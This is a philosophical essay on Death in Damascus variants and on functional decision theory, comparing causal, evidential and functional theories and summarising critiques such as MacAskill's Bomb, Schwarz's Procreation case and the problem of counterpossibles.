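Climbing Olympus is a dominated option, because Aleppo and Damascus would each be better for the man wherever Death is. CDT therefore rules out the climb, whatever his credences and however he deliberates or breaks ties. But Death is a perfect predictor, so a man who goes to either city gets 0 and a man who climbs gets 500.

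The prediction can be far from perfect. If Death is right with probability *r* wherever the man goes, climbing brings an average of 500*r* − (1 − *r*) and going to a city brings an average of 1,000(1 − *r*). Climbing is better on average when *r* exceeds 1,001/1,501, or about 67 percent.

Levinstein and Soares know of one possible exception among causal theories, a version by Wolfgang Spohn that they call very non-standard. It also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

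### Is this less contentious than Newcomb's problem?

Levinstein and Soares say that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, and that their own cases have relatively unambiguous answers. Olympus isn't obviously such a case. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem accepts that she will probably end up much poorer than people who take one, because taking one box is a dominated option, and the same reasoning rules out the climb in Olympus.

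If we remove Damascus from the table, the case becomes Newcomb's problem with different payoffs. Wherever Death is, going to Aleppo is then better than climbing. It is also ratifiable, but it leaves the man with 0, while a climber gets 500. Putting Damascus back makes the choice between the cities unstable, so whether Olympus is a better test than Newcomb's problem depends on whether that instability matters.

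Spencer and Wells are two-boxers, but they reject causal decision theory's advice in a case they call the Semi-Frustrater. A person presses a white or a black button with either hand. One button pays $100 and the other pays nothing, and a predictor has put the money behind the button he expects her not to press. She earns an extra $5 for using her right hand, but the predictor is 90 percent reliable about right-handed presses and only 50 percent reliable about left-handed ones. Right-handers therefore average 0.1 × 100 + 5 = $15, while left-handers average $50. Yet whichever button she presses, and wherever the money is, she would get $5 more by using her right hand. Spencer and Wells hold that she should use her left hand, even though this means choosing a dominated option.

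They give two reasons for treating this differently from Newcomb's problem. First, a two-boxer can be confident that she will take both boxes and that CDT ranks this highest, so CDT can guide her choice, but a right-hander who is confident about which button she will press thinks the other one is better. Second, people who take one box usually choose in a room with over $1,000,000 in it, and people who take both usually choose in a room with $1,000, so the two-boxers' poorer results may reflect the rooms, but everyone in the Semi-Frustrater chooses in a room with $105.

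The point about guidance applies fully to Olympus, because a man who is sure he is going to one city thinks the other is better. The point about equal circumstances applies only partly. A man who goes to Aleppo could have had 1,000 by staying in Damascus, so he can't complain that nothing good was available. But a man who climbs Olympus could have had 1,000 in either city and would have got at least 500 whatever he did.

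A two-boxer can therefore agree with Levinstein and Soares about Olympus by restricting CDT to problems in which it can guide the choice. That restriction would damage standard CDT, as they intended, but it wouldn't give her a reason to take one box. If she takes both boxes because she thinks nobody should ever choose a dominated option, Olympus is another example of that principle's downside but gives her no new reason to change her mind.

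### Could anyone predict the choice?

All these tests assume that Death can predict a man whose deliberation never settles. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, examines that assumption for another unstable problem, Ahmed's Newcomb insurance. A person takes an opaque box alone or together with an empty transparent one. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected her to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Before she opens it, she must also bet on the prediction. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Her total winnings are:

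| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Take both, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Take both, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

If she chooses a whole plan in advance, CDT rules out both plans that bet "right", because each does worse than one of the others whatever the prediction was. The two remaining plans are unstable, because when she is confident of taking one box, taking both looks better, and vice versa.

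Neal imagines that she registers her choice on a display that shows 1 or 2, with a button that switches between them, and that her choice becomes final at a moment she can't anticipate. If she follows CDT, she keeps pressing the button. The result depends on exactly when she presses it, so an idle thought about dinner could change the result. A predictor couldn't foresee it with even modest accuracy from statistics about people like her. He would have to simulate her thoughts in detail.

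Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and would want the real person to do well. The chooser can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, so she gives each possibility a credence of one half. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the prediction, and CDT takes that into account. Taking one box and betting "right" is now worth about 125 if her other self does the same, and no other plan would be worth more than 100. It is the only ratifiable plan, and EDT recommends it too.

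Neal leaves open whether the argument extends to other unstable problems, but the part about simulation seems to apply to Death. A man who follows CDT wavers between the cities for the same reason, and Death's task is harder because he writes his entries weeks ahead and would have to simulate everything that happens to the man in the meantime. However, Death could use habits alone to predict a man who never leaves home. The story can also stipulate that Death has the predictive ability without explaining how he got it.

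CDT doesn't reach the same sensible decision in the one-dollar version. Suppose the man has decided to stay and expects his other self to do the same. If he is real, fleeing instead would bring him 999. If he is the simulation, fleeing would send Death to Aleppo while the real man stayed safely in Damascus, which is worth 1,000. On average, fleeing is worth 999.5 and staying is worth 0. If he has decided to flee, staying is worth 999.5 and fleeing −1. Neither act is ratifiable, because the real man survives only if the two selves choose differently.

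Simulation doesn't make the coin the better option under causal decision theory either. If Death picks a city at random whenever the simulated man buys the coin, a man who has decided to buy it values the coin at 499 and each city at 499.5.

On Olympus, however, simulation does change CDT's answer. A man who has decided to climb values the climb at 500. Going to Aleppo instead would bring 1,000 if he is real and −1 if he is the simulation, an average of 499.5. Climbing is now ratifiable, by a margin of 0.5. Whether deliberation leads him to climb depends on how confident he is at the start that he will. If he thinks he is equally likely to go to either city, climbing looks better than going to either one only when he is already more than 50 percent confident that he will climb.

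## How to calculate functional decision theory's answer, and where critics find fault

*Cheating Death in Damascus* first appeared in 2017 as a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published it in 2020. In it, Levinstein and Soares criticize CDT and propose a replacement, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, a person chooses as if he were setting the output of his decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

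### One change to the causal formula

To evaluate fleeing under CDT, the man imagines going to Aleppo while Death's location stays fixed. Under FDT, he imagines that his deliberation ends in "flee". Death predicted how it would end, so in the imagined situation Death is in Aleppo too.

FDT: value of *a* = Σ P(*s* if my procedure were to output *a*) × u(*a*, *s*)

Levinstein and Soares's slogan is "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." They draw each theory as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the CDT diagram, arrows run from the man's predisposition to his act and to Death's location, and he imagines changing only the act. In the FDT diagram, his decision procedure replaces the predisposition, so changing its output changes both his act and Death's location.

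The man's procedure runs tonight, so its output can't cause the prediction Death made yesterday. Levinstein and Soares call the link between the output and the prediction subjunctive dependence. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) illustrates it with a person who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42. Neither affects the other, but they agree because both work out the same sum. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) applies the idea to two people who each know that both follow FDT and must separately decide whether to cooperate. Each should cooperate, because the same procedure settles both choices.

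In the one-dollar version, if the man's procedure outputs "stay", Death is in Damascus and staying is worth 0. If it outputs "flee", Death is in Aleppo and fleeing is worth −1, so he should stay. These values don't depend on how confident he is about what he will do, so noticing his own leanings can't reverse the ranking.

In Random Coin, buying the coin is worth 499 and going to either city is worth 0, so he should buy it. In Death on Olympus, climbing is worth 500 and going to either city is worth 0, so he should climb, although climbing is dominated.

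### Why this is not evidential decision theory

EDT gives the same numbers in all three cases. Levinstein and Soares separate the theories with a case called XOR Blackmail. A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

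Given the letter, paying would be excellent news, because it would mean that she has no termites. EDT values paying at −1,000 and refusing at −1,000,000, so it recommends paying. But paying does nothing to the termites. It only affects the circumstances in which she gets a letter:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

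Under FDT, her procedure affects the letter but not the infestation. If the chance of termites is 1 percent, being someone who would pay costs her $10,990 on average and being someone who would refuse costs $10,000. She should refuse, as CDT also recommends. (Levinstein and Soares charge her the $1,000 even where no letter comes, which makes the gap $1,000 instead of $990 but doesn't change the ranking.)

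Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) gives an example without an exotic predictor. Kidnappers toss a coin to decide whether to torture John, then show him two lights, one at a time, and erase his memory in between. Each light is red with 90 percent probability if he faces torture and 10 percent if he doesn't. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red however the coin landed. If he pays, the red light he sees may not be evidence of torture, so he becomes less confident that he faces it. EDT therefore recommends paying, while CDT and FDT don't, because paying can't change how the coin landed. The verdict depends on disputed views about how people should reason when they don't know what time it is.

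That paper defends FDT against the charge of managing the news but otherwise takes no position on its "merits or demerits". Levinstein's profile at the University of Illinois describes him as a proponent of FDT "on some days". *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a critical essay, originally counted him as the theory's only academic adherent but later corrected the number to zero.

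### Why FDT shoots in Murder Lesion

In Murder Lesion, a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and certain to miss. Levinstein and Soares argue that the lesion can't change what FDT recommends, because FDT is a fixed calculation that gives the same output for the same inputs in any brain. The lesion must therefore affect the shooting in some other way.

In their version, a person shoots or abstains automatically with probability *y*, whatever FDT recommends, and the lesion makes automatic shooting more likely. Everyone else follows FDT's recommendation. The lesion is no more common among them than in the whole population, so shooting is worth 2 and refraining is worth 0, as at the start of Mary's deliberation. Recommending shooting adds 2(1 − *y*) on average, so FDT recommends it. People who shoot may still do worse on average than people who don't, but Levinstein and Soares attribute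 this to the automatic shooters, whom no decision theory could help.

So FDT doesn't deliver Egan's verdict that only refraining is rational, at least in this version. It does recommend refraining in another of his cases, Psychopath Button. A person would like to kill all psychopaths and can do so by pressing a button, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and he doesn't want to die. Levinstein and Soares treat being a psychopath as being disposed to make choices like this one. The person's decision procedure then settles whether he is a psychopath, so he shouldn't press. They acknowledge that if psychopathy instead bypassed his reasoning, the case would resemble Murder Lesion. FDT's answer therefore depends on details that Egan's stories don't supply.

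### Supposing the impossible

Levinstein and Soares treat the man's decision procedure as a mathematical function. If it outputs "stay" from his beliefs and desires, it does so as surely as 7 × 8 gives 56. To evaluate fleeing, he then has to suppose that the same function outputs "flee" from the same inputs, which is like supposing that 7 × 8 is 57. A conditional with an impossible "if" clause is called a counterpossible. Levinstein and Soares concede that FDT needs a full theory of counterpossibles to succeed and that nobody has one, but they think the right answers are clear in the cases they discuss.

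Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) raises this objection to a different paper, Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory*, which Schwarz had refereed for a journal. The objection applies to both papers because they rely on the same kind of supposition. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if the man's procedure were to output "flee", Death would be in both Aleppo and Damascus.

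Schwarz also doubts that the man's credences would still obey the laws of probability, because the man would be certain both of the ordinary facts of arithmetic and of something those facts rule out. It is unclear how much else the man should imagine changing. If the procedure gave a different answer in this problem, it might also give different answers in others. FDT could then recommend an act here because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

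Schwarz wonders why the man can't suppose that he is the kind of person who flees, since he could have been that kind of person. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) develops this kind of proposal. The number of planets might have been odd, because there might have been nine, even though the number eight could not have been odd. Similarly, "the man's decision procedure" can mean the particular function he actually uses or whichever function he would have used. On the second reading, he supposes that he had a different procedure. Kocurek argues that this is enough for the verdicts FDT's supporters want, including staying in Damascus.

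Someone needs the impossible supposition only if he is certain which function he follows and keeps that certainty fixed while imagining a different output. Few people know themselves that well, but Kocurek notes that an artificial agent with access to its own source code might, and that the theory's developers had such agents in mind. For these cases, Kocurek suggests treating the supposition as a change in what the agent's terms mean, which lets its credences obey the laws of probability. Kocurek admits that this isn't a complete theory, because it doesn't settle which changes of meaning are reasonable.

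I think this largely answers the objection for the man in Damascus, who presumably doesn't know his own decision procedure in mathematical detail. But he still has to work out what else would be different if he had another procedure, and he can't do that just by asking what he would expect if he learned that he had it. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* points out that this would turn FDT into a form of EDT, and the man would treat even a gene that merely correlates with certain choices as if he could select it.

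### When a prediction depends on the procedure

Levinstein and Soares say that Death's prediction can depend on the man's procedure even if Death doesn't run a copy of it. Death could look up the man's location in an appointment book, and if the man thinks the book is reliable, its entry depends on his procedure. But they don't think every accurate prediction depends on the procedure of the person it is about. Suppose 99 percent of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and a blue-eyed woman knows that the predictor looked only at her eyes. They say that the prediction doesn't depend on her procedure, so she should take both boxes.

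This exclusion is easy to accept, since EDT also recommends that she take both boxes. She already knows her eye colour, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The hard cases fall between a prediction based on eye colour and the one in Death's appointment book.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill describes several predictors for Newcomb's problem that don't run anything like the person's procedure. He mainly targets Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, but had also read a version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She might know how the person has acted before, or have painted the transparent box in the person's favourite colour. On the most natural reading, FDT would take both boxes in these cases. MacAskill thinks most realistic predictions would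 be of this kind, so FDT would usually not recommend taking one box, the verdict that was supposed to motivate it.

MacAskill reports that Abram Demski, who works on related theories, replied that FDT could simply accept taking both boxes in such cases. MacAskill answers that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Isaacs and Levinstein use a looser condition, which requires the output to influence the prediction somehow but doesn't require the predictor to run the procedure. That condition covers the appointment book but doesn't provide a test for the Scots.

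A person can calculate an answer even if she doesn't know how the predictor works. Levinstein and Soares's full formula weights each possible causal diagram by her credence in it. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the prediction is perfect if it depends on her decision procedure, and fixed otherwise. Then taking one box is better whenever her credence that the prediction depends on her procedure is above 0.001.

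The original Damascus problem is much more sensitive. Suppose the man is 99 percent confident that Death's prediction depends on his procedure, and thinks that if it doesn't, Death is 90 percent likely to be in Damascus. The two possibilities combine as follows:

Stay: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1

Flee: 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 899 = 8

FDT now recommends fleeing. If the prediction depends on his procedure, staying is better by only one dollar, so a small chance that it doesn't can outweigh that advantage. The same doubt makes no difference on Olympus, where climbing is still worth at least 494 and neither city is worth more than 10.

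MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same procedure. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It computes something different from ours if the sign means what it means here, but the same thing if people there use the sign to mark positive numbers. Nothing inside the machine settles which description is right, and the same would be true of a predictor's simulation. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) declines to define when two procedures are the same, and instead tries to build a more precise variant that does what FDT was meant to do. That is a reasonable way to rescue the project, but it concedes that the original theory was incomplete.

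### MacAskill's Bomb

Even where the dependence is clear, MacAskill thinks FDT can give terrible advice. In his example, a person must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn him to death if he takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated him and would have put the bomb in Left only if she expected him to take Right. She left a note saying that she predicted Right, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions. He is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

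FDT recommends Left, because if his procedure were to output "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, in which case there would be no bomb and he would save $100. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. FDT violates a principle MacAskill proposes, Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires someone who is certain what each option will bring to take the best one.

In a reply below the critique, Demski defends the choice using updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. Under this theory, a person evaluates a whole policy using the probabilities he would assign before learning which situation he is in. By those probabilities, someone who would take Left even on seeing the bomb burns only if the predictor errs, while someone who would take Right almost always pays $100. Taking Left is the better policy unless he values his life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

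MacAskill objected to judging choices by earlier probabilities. If I expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that I prefer hummus, I should choose hummus. Demski agrees, because "choose whichever you turn out to like" was the best policy all along. That answers the sandwich example, but it doesn't explain why the man should follow his earlier policy once he can see the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) suggests treating theories like FDT as theories of commitment, which seems to better describe what he would be doing if he took Left.

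Bomb isn't a direct objection to FDT's answer in Damascus. The man doesn't know where Death is, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply. But someone who rejects FDT because of Bomb needs another reason to think the man should stay.

### Does FDT do better?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT partly by claiming that people who follow it get more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on whether we only compare people in the same situation or also count which situations they get into. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. A person who already faces this demand does far better by paying, as CDT recommends. But FDT recommends refusing, and blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse, so someone who follows FDT may do better over a lifetime.

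Schwarz uses his Procreation case to argue that FDT can do badly even on the broader measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children, although he already exists. People who follow CDT in his position have much better lives.

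A commenter on Schwarz's post replies that if every father were certain to choose as his son does, the chain could never have started, because the first man in it had no such reason to have children. The commenter adds that if the link is only probable, FDT still does better, because following it makes a person more likely to exist. Schwarz had the probable version in mind and sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT does better there. The commenter counts not existing as a loss, while Schwarz compares only the lives of people who exist, so they too disagree about how to measure which theory does better.

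Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the person behaves, or would behave, in that problem. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz tests this restriction with Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as before, but a demon has filled the opaque one only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone should now take both boxes, which gives $1,000 to those who would take one box in the original problem and $1,001,000 to those who would take two.

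This case is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because the payoff depends on behaviour in another problem. Schwarz sees no reason to think it less fair than Newcomb's problem, which also rewards a disposition. One could reply that people often reward trustworthiness and rarely punish it, so ordinary life is more like the original case than the revenge case, but FDT's advantage would then depend on what our world is like. MacAskill adds that even if FDT were the best theory to live by, it wouldn't follow that each act it recommends is right. For example, a causalist can hold that it is best to be someone who cooperates, but that defecting is the better act.

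Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticises Levinstein and Soares for asserting that EDT is right and CDT wrong about cases like Death in Damascus without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Sjölander judges theories from the point of view of a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow one theory, for instance through education. By this measure, the best theory is the one that would give the population the highest average utility.

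Sjölander assumes that people have correct beliefs about the quantities their theory uses, and that the theory affects their utility only through their acts. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT. The best theory is Sjölander's "personal decision theory", in which each person maximises what an act would bring them, rather than the average for people like them.

Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because a predictor may detect which theory a person follows. With $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 at stake in the other, EDT does better than CDT if the predictor is over 0.1 percentage points more likely to expect two-boxing when people follow CDT instead of EDT. If the difference is smaller, CDT does better. Sjölander doesn't evaluate FDT separately, but the result covers any theory that has everyone take one box, if theories that recommend the same act lead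 to the same predictions.

The same measure also applies to the one-dollar version. If Death's predictions adjust to what people are taught, everyone dies whether they are taught to stay or to flee, but those taught to flee also lose a dollar. If the predictions don't adjust, the policy-maker should have everyone flee if Death has chosen Damascus for more than 50.05 percent of them, and stay if he has chosen it for fewer.
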